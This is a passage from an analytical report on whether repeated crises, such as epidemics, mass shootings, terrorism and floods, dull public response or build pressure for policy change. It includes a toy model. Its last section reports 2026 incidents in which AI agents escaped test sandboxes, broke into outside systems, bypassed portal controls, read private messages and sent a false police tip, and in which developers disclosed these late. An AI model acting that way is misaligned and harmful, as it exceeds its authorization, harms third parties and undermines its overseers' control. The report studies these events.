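Prospect blames the weaker global response on the American retreat from international health work. The United States completed its withdrawal from the WHO in January 2026, ending funding that had paid for a fifth of the agency's emergency work, according to the Hindustan Times editorial. The retreat was already affecting outbreak responses in January 2025, when Ebola appeared in Uganda while most American funding was suspended. UN agencies and charities asked for $11.2 million and had found $4.6 million by redirecting their own funds, according to The Independent (Uganda)'s *UN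 launches $11m appeal to fund response* (2025).

The order that began the withdrawal cited the WHO's handling of COVID-19, so the previous pandemic weakened the response to the next one by making people angry at the institutions in charge, rather than by making governments lose interest.

### Numbers without feeling

COVID-19 lasted for years, so researchers could watch reactions change within a single emergency. Dyer and Kolic (2020), in *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic*, analysed about 20 million posts from 12 countries, sent between 10 March and 14 June 2020. They counted words associated with death, emotion and analytical thinking, and compared the counts with each country's death figures.

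People wrote more and more about death, but their tone became less emotional and more analytical. The words near mentions of casualties also became less emotional. Attention to deaths rose along a flattening curve, which is consistent with diminishing sensitivity.

Dyer and Kolic call this psychophysical numbing. Their study is the best direct evidence that emotion faded during a mass-casualty event, because they measured the tone of discussion as well as its volume. But it doesn't fully separate numbing from more ordinary explanations. In much of Europe the daily death toll peaked in April and then fell, so by June people had reason to be calmer. The mix of people posting may also have changed, with fewer frightened newcomers and more people who followed the statistics every day.

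A second wave of Covid would have been a better test of whether people had become numb to the deaths. In January 2021, Britain's daily death toll passed its April 2020 peak. If people had become numb, posts about those deaths should have been less emotional than posts about a similar number in April. The study's data end too soon for this comparison.

### Can a crisis that lasts for years focus attention?

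DeLeo and colleagues compared the first months of COVID-19 with Birkland's definition of a focusing event and found that the pandemic met only part of the definition. It was rare and harmful, but it built up over weeks and affected the whole world instead of one place, and officials knew about it before most of the public did. It still dominated attention in the news and Congress much as a focusing event would.

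The researchers report that a rise of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million in a quarter, went with an increase of more than 300 per cent in *New York Times* stories. The figures were 39 per cent for the 2014 Ebola epidemic and 32 per cent for SARS, the respiratory disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003. These percentages are probably too low, because the researchers read them directly from the model's coefficients, and models of this kind normally work on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the COVID-19 coefficient of 3.394 would mean about 30 times as many stories (e^3.394 ≈ 30).

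The estimates show no sign that each new disease got less attention than the one before. A one-standard-deviation rise in a disease's case count had about the same effect on attention for Ebola in 2014 as for SARS in 2003, and a far greater effect for COVID-19. But the diseases differed so much in size and in their threat to Americans that this is weak evidence against habituation.

DeLeo and colleagues propose sorting crises by how fast the harm builds and how long it lasts. Most Ebola outbreaks before 2014 were short and built slowly, and American policymakers ignored them. SARS was also short but built quickly, like the hurricanes and terrorist attacks that Birkland had in mind. COVID-19 built quickly and lasted a long time, and the researchers suggest that such a crisis opens several successive policy windows. People also seemed to notice milestones, such as the hundred-thousandth death,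 more than the daily count.

Bird flu is especially relevant to recurring harms because it was a slow, long-running threat. From 2003 it infected no more than 120 people a year, but scientists feared that it would start spreading easily between humans. American officials used the time to rethink who would manage a health emergency and who would be liable for a vaccine's side effects. In November 2005 President Bush asked for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic, and Congress soon approved $3.8 billion. Hurricane Katrina, which had embarrassed his government that summer, probably helped. Still, a series of small outbreaks led to serious preparation because experts could say what they might lead to.

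Between March and August 2020, Congress passed eleven laws related to COVID-19, including a $2 trillion relief package. DeLeo and colleagues point out that these laws paid for relief, tests and treatment, and that none aimed to prevent the next pandemic. They expected Congress to reform public health once the crisis receded, but it did so only in part. A 2022 law created a White House office for pandemic preparedness and required Senate approval of the CDC's director, but the following year Congress let the country's main preparedness law lapse.

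### The dispute over pandemic fatigue

In March 2020 the British government said it had to time restrictions carefully because people would tire of them. Hundreds of behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking for the evidence. The idea persisted, and that autumn the WHO's European office described "pandemic fatigue" as a gradual loss of motivation to follow protective advice.

In *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours and hypothesized pandemic fatigue*, Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues (2021) looked for evidence of pandemic fatigue. They used surveys of almost 240,000 people in 14 countries, taken between March and December 2020, and data on movement and government rules from 124 countries. People practised less physical distancing as the months passed, though the decline slowed and partly reversed towards the end of the year. The decline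 was smaller in countries where people trusted one another more. People wore masks more over the same period.

The British psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury argued in the *BMJ* in January 2021 that the idea of fatigue misrepresented people's behaviour. In British surveys, more than 90 per cent of people said they were following most rules, though many believed that others were not. That mistaken impression could have arisen because rule-breaking is more visible than staying at home. The main exception was self-isolation after symptoms or contact with a case, which many people did not complete. Reicher and Drury blamed a lack of money and practical help, since someone without sick pay may not be able to afford ten days at home.

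The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Petherick and colleagues found a real decline, but only in behaviour that is hard to keep up. General weariness should have reduced mask-wearing too. Staying apart also gets harder over time, as savings run out and lonely people get lonelier, so someone could be just as worried in October as in April and still see more friends. Galanis and colleagues' model of disasters and budgets is based on the same distinction between people who stop caring and people who can no longer pay.

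The surveys rely on self-reports, and some people will have exaggerated how well they behaved. That would raise the overall figures, but it would hide a decline only if people exaggerated more over time.

The mistake was also harmful. A government that expects fatigue may delay restrictions or blame the public, but it will offer sick pay if it expects hardship.

### What SARS left behind

SARS infected about 8,000 people and killed fewer than 800, and health workers had stopped it by the summer of 2003. It led to the regulations under which the WHO now declares emergencies, whereas in a cycle of panic and neglect, governments would soon have forgotten it.

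The WHO's member states agreed in 1995 to revise the International Health Regulations, which covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, but made little progress. SARS showed the need for revision, because China concealed the early outbreak and the old rules did not oblige it to report a new disease. Member states adopted the revised regulations in 2005. The new rules require countries to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a potential international emergency, and to maintain a basic ability to detect outbreaks. This is close to Kingdon's account of a policy window, since a proposal already existed when the crisis came.

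The places that SARS hit hardest prepared for the next outbreak. Hong Kong set up a Centre for Health Protection in 2004, and Taiwan created a command centre that it used against COVID-19 sixteen years later. On 31 December 2019, the day China reported a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan, Taiwanese officials began boarding flights arriving from the city to check passengers. Taiwan recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020. South Korea learned more from MERS, a disease caused by a related virus. After a 2015 outbreak killed 38 people there, the government changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly.

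Being an island helped Taiwan, and New Zealand did almost as well without any experience of SARS. China also built a national system for reporting infectious diseases after SARS, but local officials failed to use it properly in December 2019. Remembering a disaster can lead a country to build an institution without ensuring that officials will use it. Even so, Taiwan kept its command centre through sixteen mostly quiet years, so neglect isn't inevitable.

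### An agreement without its annex

COVID-19 has so far produced two changes in international law. In June 2024 member states amended the 2005 regulations and added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The amendments took effect in September 2025, although the United States had rejected them. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which commits countries to stronger prevention and fairer access to vaccines and treatments. Negotiators had started work in December 2021, missed a deadline in 2024, and kept working after most people had stopped thinking about the pandemic.

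The agreement left out the hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under the annex, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return receive a share of the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until they have settled the annex. In May 2026 negotiators asked for more time, and the talks could run until the assembly of May 2027 or end sooner at a special session, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reports.

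The dispute is about which side should make a concession first. Developed countries want researchers and companies to be able to use genetic sequences anonymously. Developing countries reply that nobody could then make a company share a vaccine it had made from their data, as Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* explains. Negotiators also had yet to agree on which laboratories and databases would take part, or on what "pathogens with pandemic potential" means, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), from Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries.

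The largest Ebola epidemic in Congo's history began in the middle of these talks. The annex is meant for outbreaks like this one, in which African countries need a vaccine against a rare virus and none has been approved. Yet the epidemic has not sped up the negotiations much. Some delegations told Third World Network in September that, with so much at stake, there was no reason to rush. On 13 November, after a ninth round of talks, member states were still negotiating and reaffirmed their aim of finishing in time for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

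The talks would be slow whether or not governments have become used to Ebola. Another outbreak makes the annex more urgent but does not settle who should pay for it, just as more ransomware attacks did not settle whether victims should pay ransoms. Even if the assembly adopts the annex next May, the agreement will take effect only after 60 countries ratify it, more than seven years after the first cases of COVID-19.

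## Can many moderate crises add up to the force of one large one?

The American law on reporting cyberattacks followed several incidents, and no single attack explains Britain's plan to ban some ransom payments. Both look like accumulation, in which pressure from successive events adds up until policy changes. If accumulation is common, a government that did nothing after five floods might act after a sixth because of the pressure built up by the first five. Habituation, if it is stronger, would instead make the government less worried by each flood than by the one before.

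### Clearer problems, readier answers

Under Birkland's definition, a focusing event must be rare. O'Donovan (2017) argued in *An Assessment of Aggregate Focusing Events, Disaster Experience, and Policy Change* that rarity matters less than the accumulation of events over several years, because policy problems are ambiguous. After one flood, officials can blame freak rain, a neglected levee or houses in the wrong place, and each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the same streets flood again after the levee has been repaired, the location becomes the obvious explanation.

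O'Donovan tested this on buyouts, in which a government pays people to leave flood-prone land. Buyouts suit the argument because few people would support one unless they expected the place to flood again. O'Donovan used data on when American states adopted buyout policies and built indices of the focusing events in the ten years before each change. The results supported the classic account that a focusing event can trigger policy change. The total over the three years before adoption also seemed to matter, but O'Donovan calls that finding exploratory. A researcher who tries several time spans is more likely to find one that fits by chance, so the evidence for the classic account is stronger than the evidence for accumulation.

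DeLeo and colleagues put the finding more strongly. They cite O'Donovan as evidence that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, and that windows open as experience builds up, including that of neighbouring places. This isn't independent support, because their co-author Kristin Taylor appears to be O'Donovan under a later name.

Nohrstedt and colleagues found no link between the number of disasters a country suffers and improvement in its policies, which counts against the idea that crises add up. But they measured disaster policy as a whole, whereas O'Donovan looked at one concrete policy. Repeated crises might add up to enough force to bring about a remedy as specific as a buyout, even if the effect doesn't show up in an average across policies.

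Birkland found something similar in American aviation security. A bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, and TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996. Many people suspected a bomb then too, though investigators eventually blamed a fuel tank. Both disasters led to long debates about airport security. When Congress overhauled the system within ten weeks of September 11, 2001, many of the ideas were already "on the shelf", as Birkland put it. The two earlier disasters had added to these ideas but hadn't created enough pressure to adopt them all, which took a far larger event. In this weaker kind of accumulation, moderate crises lead to more reform after the next large one but can't replace it.

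### Long calm, sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the best-known theory in which neglected problems eventually force a large change. They called it punctuated equilibrium, a term biologists had coined for species that stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. Political leaders can attend to only a few problems at a time. They leave the rest to officials who follow standard procedures and often lack the authority to make important decisions. Policy therefore stays the same as conditions change, until a problem grows too large to ignore and leaders rush to address it.

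Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, describe disproportionate information processing, in which governments respond too little to most signals and too much to a few. Walgrave and Vliegenthart, in *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, describe the main explanation for this, friction. Because laws are hard to change, pressure builds up until it overcomes the barriers and is released all at once.

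The evidence comes mostly from budgets. If governments adjusted spending in proportion to many small, independent signals, yearly changes would form a bell curve. Real budgets have far more tiny changes and far more huge ones, with fewer moderate changes in between. Statisticians call such a distribution leptokurtic and measure it by its kurtosis:

K = average of (x − μ)⁴ ÷ σ⁴

Here x is a yearly change, μ is the average change and σ is the standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A budget that over twenty years had nine rises and nine cuts of 1 per cent, one rise of 10 per cent and one cut of 10 per cent would have a kurtosis of about 8.4. Weible writes in *Policy Dynamics* that researchers have confirmed the pattern in about two dozen countries besides the United States, including China and Brazil. It also appears in American lawmaking, court decisions and executive orders.

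These distributions show that policy moves in jumps, but not that accumulated errors cause the jumps. Walgrave and Vliegenthart describe a rival explanation, cascading, in which politicians copy one another until a small shift becomes a large one. Disasters also come in many small sizes and a few enormous ones, so a government that responded to each in exact proportion would produce a similar curve without any build-up of errors.

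Punctuated equilibrium also separates two kinds of pressure. Public alarm may fade, but the gap between a problem and the policy meant to deal with it can grow whether or not anyone is alarmed. People could get used to flooding while their levees became less and less adequate. Habituation would then act as friction, delaying policy change and making it larger when it came. This is the best reason to think that habituation need not last forever. But the theory gives no way to predict which flood will end it, and a town could wait decades.

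Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont (2025), in *Policymaking in times of crisis*, introduce 14 studies showing that crises often challenge existing policy, but that lasting change depends on institutions, leaders and political incentives. Two of the studies bear on O'Donovan's argument. In one, Casey and Maley examine Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. They argue that an organisation learns from a crisis only if its leaders face up to what went wrong and explain it, and that otherwise old routines return. Repeated disasters may therefore leave a problem as ambiguous as before if nobody in charge interprets them.

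Bevan and Greene tracked British secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under existing laws, from 1987 to 2022. The number of these rules fell steeply in nearly every policy area after the change of government in 2015 and the Brexit crisis that followed. A government dealing with one crisis after another may have less capacity to act on any of them, however much pressure it feels.

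### Mass shootings

Many Americans believe that mass shootings change nothing. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) tested this belief using the 20,409 firearm bills that state legislators introduced between 1990 and 2014, of which 3,199 became law. The study matched the bills with 169 shootings that killed at least four people, excluding gang violence and killings within families.

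They compared what happened in a state after a shooting with what happened in other states over the same period. Shootings are hard to predict, so a difference that appears afterwards is probably a result of the shooting. Their main equation was:

expected bills = exp(α + λ + δt + β × Shoot + γX)

α is the state's usual level of activity, λ is whatever affected every state that year, and δt is the state's own trend. Shoot is 1 if the state had a mass shooting the year before and 0 otherwise. X stands for other conditions, such as unemployment. The estimate of β works out at about 0.14, which means 15 per cent more bills (e^0.14 ≈ 1.15), or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death raised the number by 2.3 per cent. When the researchers assigned imaginary shootings to states at random, the effect disappeared.

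So legislators were still reacting after a long series of shootings. But 15 per cent is an average, and a state's fifth shooting may have had more or less effect than its first. The equation can't show which, because it leaves out how many shootings a state had already had. Luca and colleagues did find that past gun bills made little difference to current ones. They also found no significant effect of shootings on gun bills in neighbouring states, which is weak evidence against the idea that people learn from disasters next door. The equation can't detect a reaction that spread across the whole country, because λ absorbs it.

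Kingdon noticed that a plane crash that kills 200 people gets more attention than 200 fatal car accidents. Research on gun deaths gives a rough measure of this difference. Mass shootings caused about 0.13 per cent of American gun deaths in the years studied, but Luca and colleagues estimate that one death in a mass shooting has as much effect on gun bills as about 125 deaths in separate homicides. The estimate is imprecise, and the two groups of victims differ in ways that may affect how politicians respond. Even so, it suggests that the same number of deaths can have less political effect when they are spread across many events.

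Pressure from a crisis can also change policy in an unexpected direction. In states where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect under Democrats, and none on laws tightening restrictions. Both parties did tighten restrictions after shootings that killed ten or more people, but that result is based on only 11 cases. All the results on whether laws loosened or tightened restrictions cover just 37 per cent of enacted laws, because the people classifying them often disagreed or couldn't tell which a law did.

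Florida has both tightened and loosened its gun laws. In 2018, less than a month after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, its Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21. The following year it allowed teachers to carry guns in class.

Organisation explains the loosening of gun laws better than voting does. *Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf, 2021) found that a mass shooting reduced the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the county where it happened. But supporters of gun rights were more likely than supporters of gun control to write to politicians and donate money, and gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association.

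If organisation matters this much, the effects of shootings could build up through it. Christopher Poliquin, one of the paper's co-authors, told UCLA Anderson Review that he expects gun-control advocates to be better informed and readier with specific policies each time the issue makes news. Their opponents organise too, and more than 400 cities and towns had passed resolutions against enforcing new gun laws.

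The strongest evidence for accumulation comes from 2022. A gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, and ten days later another killed 21 at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A month after that, Congress passed its first significant gun-control law in almost thirty years. It had passed nothing comparable after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012. The difference may have been better organisation or the short gap between the two shootings. The second explanation fits Kingdon's idea that two accidents close together look like a trend.

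### Living with terrorism

Israel during the second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, is a common example of a society that got used to attacks. Bombers struck buses, cafés and restaurants, and the violence had killed more than 900 Israelis by April 2004. Waxman (2011) argues in *Living with terror, not Living in Terror* that the attacks affected Israelis seriously but did not demoralise them or cause major, lasting changes in their behaviour. He attributes this to people growing accustomed to terrorism and to the resilience of Israeli society.

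It is hard to tell from the outside whether people have grown used to crises or are resilient. Someone who goes back to a café a week after a bombing may no longer be frightened, or may be frightened and go anyway. After the London Bridge attack, USA Today asked in the headline of *London terror* (2017) whether people were becoming "apathetic – or resilient". The distinction matters because a frightened person who carries on as normal may still demand government action.

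Traffic records from 2001 to 2004 suggest that Israelis kept reacting to attacks. Even several years into the violence, the amount of traffic and the rate of fatal accidents still changed after an attack. The changes came sooner as time went on, perhaps because people learned from one another how to behave after a bombing, but the earlier timing does not show whether the reactions grew weaker or stronger.

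Israeli policy changed far more than daily life did. In March 2002, at the end of the uprising's deadliest month for Israelis, a bomber killed 30 people at a Passover meal in a hotel in Netanya. Two days later the army began its largest operation in the West Bank since 1967. That summer Israel started building a barrier in and around the West Bank, an idea that had circulated since the 1990s and that Prime Minister Ariel Sharon had resisted. Terrorism could also change how people voted even if they had grown used to it. The economists Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor found that an attack in the three months before an election raised the local vote for right-wing parties by more than one percentage point.

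The Israeli case is better evidence for accumulation than the gun laws, but the Netanya bombing was the deadliest of the uprising, so a single large event may explain much of the timing. Israel could also act alone, while a government that needs support from its legislature or another country faces more obstacles to acting.

Chronic terrorism did not prevent Israelis from reacting strongly to the much worse Hamas attack of October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people. Cavari and Efrat, in a study introduced by Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont, compared 19 national polls from April 2022 to April 2024. Party loyalty and trust in government strongly shaped how Israelis responded to the government's 2023 plan to restrict the courts, but not how they responded to the attack.

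Other researchers in the collection studied more than 21 years of Israeli cabinet meetings, a period that included three national crises. Even during a crisis, prime ministers rarely used their power to change the cabinet's agenda at the last minute, because the agenda was part of the bargain that held their coalitions together. A crisis that unites the public can therefore leave the routine work of government almost unchanged.

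*Societal Adjustments to the Threat of Terrorist Attacks* (Spilerman and Stecklov, 2008) contrasts the United States and western Europe, where a few horrific events shaped public awareness of the threat, with countries that live with chronic terrorism. The comparison suggests that a country's response to an attack depends partly on the attacks it is used to.

### A model with invented numbers

A simple model can show how accumulation and habituation might combine. All its numbers are invented for easy arithmetic, so the results show only what follows from the assumptions.

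Each event has a severity, x. People compare it with a baseline, B, which is the severity they have come to expect. Their surprise, S, is the difference, and it can't fall below zero:

S = max(0, x − B)

The baseline starts at 0. After each event it moves halfway towards that event's severity:

new B = B + ½(x − B)

Political pressure, P, keeps 80 per cent of its last value and adds the new surprise:

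new P = 0.8 × P + S

Policy changes when pressure reaches 25. The second equation represents habituation and the third represents accumulation.

Suppose an event of severity 10 happens three times. The first is a complete surprise, so pressure is 10 and the baseline rises to 5. The second causes a surprise of only 5, so pressure becomes 0.8 × 10 + 5 = 13 and the baseline rises to 7.5. The third adds 2.5, slightly less than the 2.6 that has faded since the second, so pressure slips to 12.9.

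| Events | Surprise at each | Pressure after each | Does policy change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 30 | 30 | 30 | Yes, at once |
| Three of 10 | 10, 5, 2.5 | 10, 13, 12.9 | No |
| Four of 10, with no habituation | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 18, 24.4, 29.5 | Yes, at the fourth |
| Growing by half: 10, 15, 22.5 | 10, 10, 12.5 | 10, 18, 26.9 | Yes, at the third |

One event of 30 and three events of 10 cause the same total harm, but the single event produces more than twice as much pressure. Adding more events of 10 never raises pressure above 13, because each causes less surprise than the last. Without habituation, when the baseline stays at 0, the fourth event of 10 changes policy.

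When each event is 50% more severe than the last, the baseline can't catch up, and policy changes at the third event. Those three events do more total harm than the single event of 30, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But five events of 10 do even more harm and don't change policy. In this model, the trend in severity matters more than the number of events.

The growth has to be fast, though. If each event is only a tenth worse than the last, policy doesn't change until the sixteenth, which has a severity of almost 42. A severity of 30 would have been enough if that event had come first. A problem that worsens gradually can therefore become very serious before policy changes.

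Moderate events also affect the response to a later large one. An event of 30 that follows three events of 10 raises pressure to 31.6, slightly more than it would alone, because some of the earlier pressure remains. After eight events of 10, the same event raises pressure to only 24.4 and policy stays the same, because a long run of events leaves people expecting trouble and no longer pressing for change.

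These results depend on how quickly people adjust. If the baseline moved only a tenth of the way towards each event, a steady run of events of size 10 would change policy at the fifth. Moore and colleagues' work on tweets about the weather suggests that people adjust within a few years, but nobody has measured how quickly they adjust to ransomware or epidemics.

The model doesn't account for time, so it treats five floods in a year the same as five in a century, although a quiet decade should let both the baseline and the pressure fall. It assumes that all pressure pushes policy in the same direction, whereas mass shootings led some legislatures to loosen gun laws. It also omits competing news and budgets, though Galanis and colleagues show how a disaster can increase concern about the climate while reducing what a government spends on it. Finally, it uses 25 as the threshold for every kind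 of change, when a treaty presumably needs far more pressure than an emergency grant.

The model's most important omission is the effect that O'Donovan's argument depends on. An event that surprises nobody achieves nothing in the model, but in reality it might still make the problem clearer or give advocates time to prepare a proposal. A falling threshold could represent this. Suppose the threshold drops by 4 with each event after the first. A steady run of 10s then changes policy at the fifth event, when pressure has faded to 9.9 but the threshold has fallen to 9. Policy changes even though people are less alarmed than they were at the start, because the change has become easier to make.

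## How have the public and governments reacted to the AI incidents of 2026?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its experimental AI agents had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into another company's servers. The victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks in many steps without a person approving each one. About 700 of them took part over two and a half days, according to a legal complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

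Hugging Face said it had contained the breach, according to *When AI Goes Rogue* (Stewarts, 2026), a law firm's analysis of who would pay for such an attack. By 30 July OpenAI had disclosed that the agents also reached four other public services (Abdullahi, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, 2026). For people outside those companies, the event was close to a near miss, since far worse could have happened. Similar cases came to light within weeks, so it is possible to observe how people respond to a new kind of recurring problem almost from its start.

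### From July to December

In some of the later incidents, as in the first, agents did something their developer had not authorised. In others, criminals or spies used AI agents, which did roughly what their operators intended.

The public often learned late about the first kind of incident. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). In June, OpenAI agents had also bypassed controls on an Australian government website (The Hacker News, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files*). OpenAI told Australia 84 days after the breach, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga.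 According to the same article, Anthropic, a rival developer, took 72 days to notice that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police.

The second kind usually came to light through victims and investigators. Spain's data protection agency is looking into a reported breach by an AI agent (Townsend, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, 2026). In November reporters linked an AI attack tool to a break-in to a system used by American intelligence analysts (IBTimes UK, *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About*, 2026). In the latest case, from early December, a company fought off an attack and then found evidence of two others (Help Net Security, *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*, 2026). Around the same time, Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* collected complaints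 about agents that Meta and xAI had given to ordinary users.

The table lists the main cases in the order the public learned of them.

| Became public | What happened | Known harm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test | Breach contained; agents reached four other services | Stewarts, Abdullahi |
| 30 July | Anthropic's models reached outside systems during tests that should have been offline | 15 outside systems installed a malicious package | TechRadar |
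| Early September | OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki forum | Loss of control over the forum | MacDonald |
| September | An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | No patient records found | The Hacker News |
| 16 September | An AI agent reportedly got into a system holding personal data in Spain | Exposure of personal data, under investigation | Townsend |
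| Autumn | An Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police in July | A false report in police hands for 72 days | TechRadar |
| 24 November | Hackers entered an unclassified research system used by the CIA | Possible exposure of what analysts were studying | IBTimes UK |
| Late November | Meta's Muse agent read an employee's private messages; xAI's agents tried 31 times to open work accounts | Loss of privacy at Meta; no data lost in the xAI case | Daily Caller News Foundation |
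| 3 December | An attacker's agent failed at Perplexity but got into two other companies | Control of a customer's workspace at one, theft of stored passwords at the other | Help Net Security |

The date of the Anthropic disclosure comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic mainly blamed its own testing arrangements. A misunderstanding with a contractor had left the machines connected to the internet, while the models had been told they were in a simulation.

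The harm in these cases was nearly all lost privacy, lost control of a system or the cost of cleaning up. This is far milder than the harm from a flood or an epidemic, and milder than that from the worst ransomware attacks. AI's role was also sometimes uncertain. Investigators have not publicly confirmed which tool the CIA's attackers used. On CNN, the security specialist David Kennedy described AI agents that stole a company's data and encrypted its files in 14 minutes, but Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified his account.

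In November the press also reported a break-in at an FBI database, outages at Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and an intrusion into an Air Force cloud system early in the year. Business Standard's *Hackers breach US Air Force cloud system, but critical operations safe* (2026) lists them alongside worries about AI but doesn't establish that AI caused them. Officials thought repairs to flaws found by AI had likely caused that month's halt to flights. The transportation secretary later attributed the halt to the misconfigured router, which could either correct the officials' account or add to it, so an explanation that arrives weeks later can determine whether an event counts as an AI incident.

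### Why the counts disagree

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms, added 109 entries from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) and the roundup that followed it. This 36 per cent rise is a poor guide to how many incidents happened.

An event enters the count when an editor writes it up, sometimes years afterwards. Of the first 122 entries in the May-to-July batch, only about a third are from those three months, and one is from 2020. Atherton spent part of the spring searching news sources in the Balkans for cases that English-language media had missed. In the summer he worked backwards through reports of faked political videos in Kosovo. Both searches added clusters of older events, so more searching can raise the count.

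Most entries have little to do with runaway agents. Scams that use faked video or voices formed the largest group in both batches. AI agents and cyberattacks together accounted for 12 entries in the first batch and 11 in the second. The second batch closed before Atherton had processed several agent cases from late July, so the database's totals exclude much of what alarmed people that summer.

Totals for runaway agents alone vary even more. In September, *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counted five known cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to the TechRadar article, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. California says OpenAI alone admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though IBTimes UK notes that these were the company's own reports,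 not confirmed attacks. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026), Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, relayed an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents at more than one company. Most had no known effect outside the company.

These figures may all be right, because one person counts break-ins and another counts every forbidden action. But someone who hears "five" one week and "tens of thousands" the next can't easily tell whether the danger is growing. A success or failure rate on a fixed test would be more informative. Cross cites one from Britain's AI Security Institute, whose researchers saw agents act without permission on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Repeating the same test on each new model would show a trend, which an archive of news stories can't do.

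### One famous case and many small ones

To test whether attention faded, researchers would have to count news stories or searches in the first few weeks after each disclosure and adjust for how much harm each incident did. They could follow DeLeo and colleagues' study of epidemics, but quarterly counts would be too coarse for incidents that came days apart. The evidence below is less direct.

The Hugging Face attack in July, the first of the incidents, has remained the one people cite. California sued OpenAI over it in November and used the other incidents as supporting evidence. In December, lawyers at Stewarts built their analysis of insurance around the same attack. People similarly compare oil spills with the *Exxon Valdez*. A simple count of stories about each incident would therefore credit the July attack with coverage that later incidents helped to produce.

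Specialists have begun to treat rogue agents as a routine category. On 8 October Hackmageddon, a website that keeps timelines of cyberattacks, opened a live dashboard of such incidents with charts by company and type of agent (*Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). The dashboard shows sustained interest among people who follow security closely. It also suggests that rogue agents are becoming an indicator in Kingdon's sense, with new incidents added to a chart whether or not they make headlines.

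Incidents that affected people in a new way still drew attention. Meta's staff were alarmed when Muse read private messages, and they reported unprompted actions by the agent in more than 24 internal posts. Signal, the messaging service involved, responded by blocking screenshots. Meta called the cases isolated.

### What can the polls show?

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC conducted the most detailed poll since July, interviewing American adults from 24 to 28 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent said the pace of AI development was "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

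Americans were uneasy about AI long before the incidents of 2026. In July 2023 a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters found that 72 per cent preferred to slow AI development and 8 per cent to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). A think tank that favours caution commissioned the poll. The two polls asked different questions of different groups, so the fall from 72 per cent to September's 64 per cent doesn't mean that people have become calmer. But the September figure can't by itself show a surge in unease either.

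Polls that repeat the same question better show the trend before 2026. The Pew Research Center found that 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, up 13 points since 2021, while only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned, according to Daily Kos' *Where do people fit into an AI future?* (2025). In a December 2025 poll of registered voters, 63 per cent were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. In both polls, worry grew by about 3 to 4 points a year. If the incidents of 2026 added to it, worry should rise clearly faster than that in the next round of each poll.

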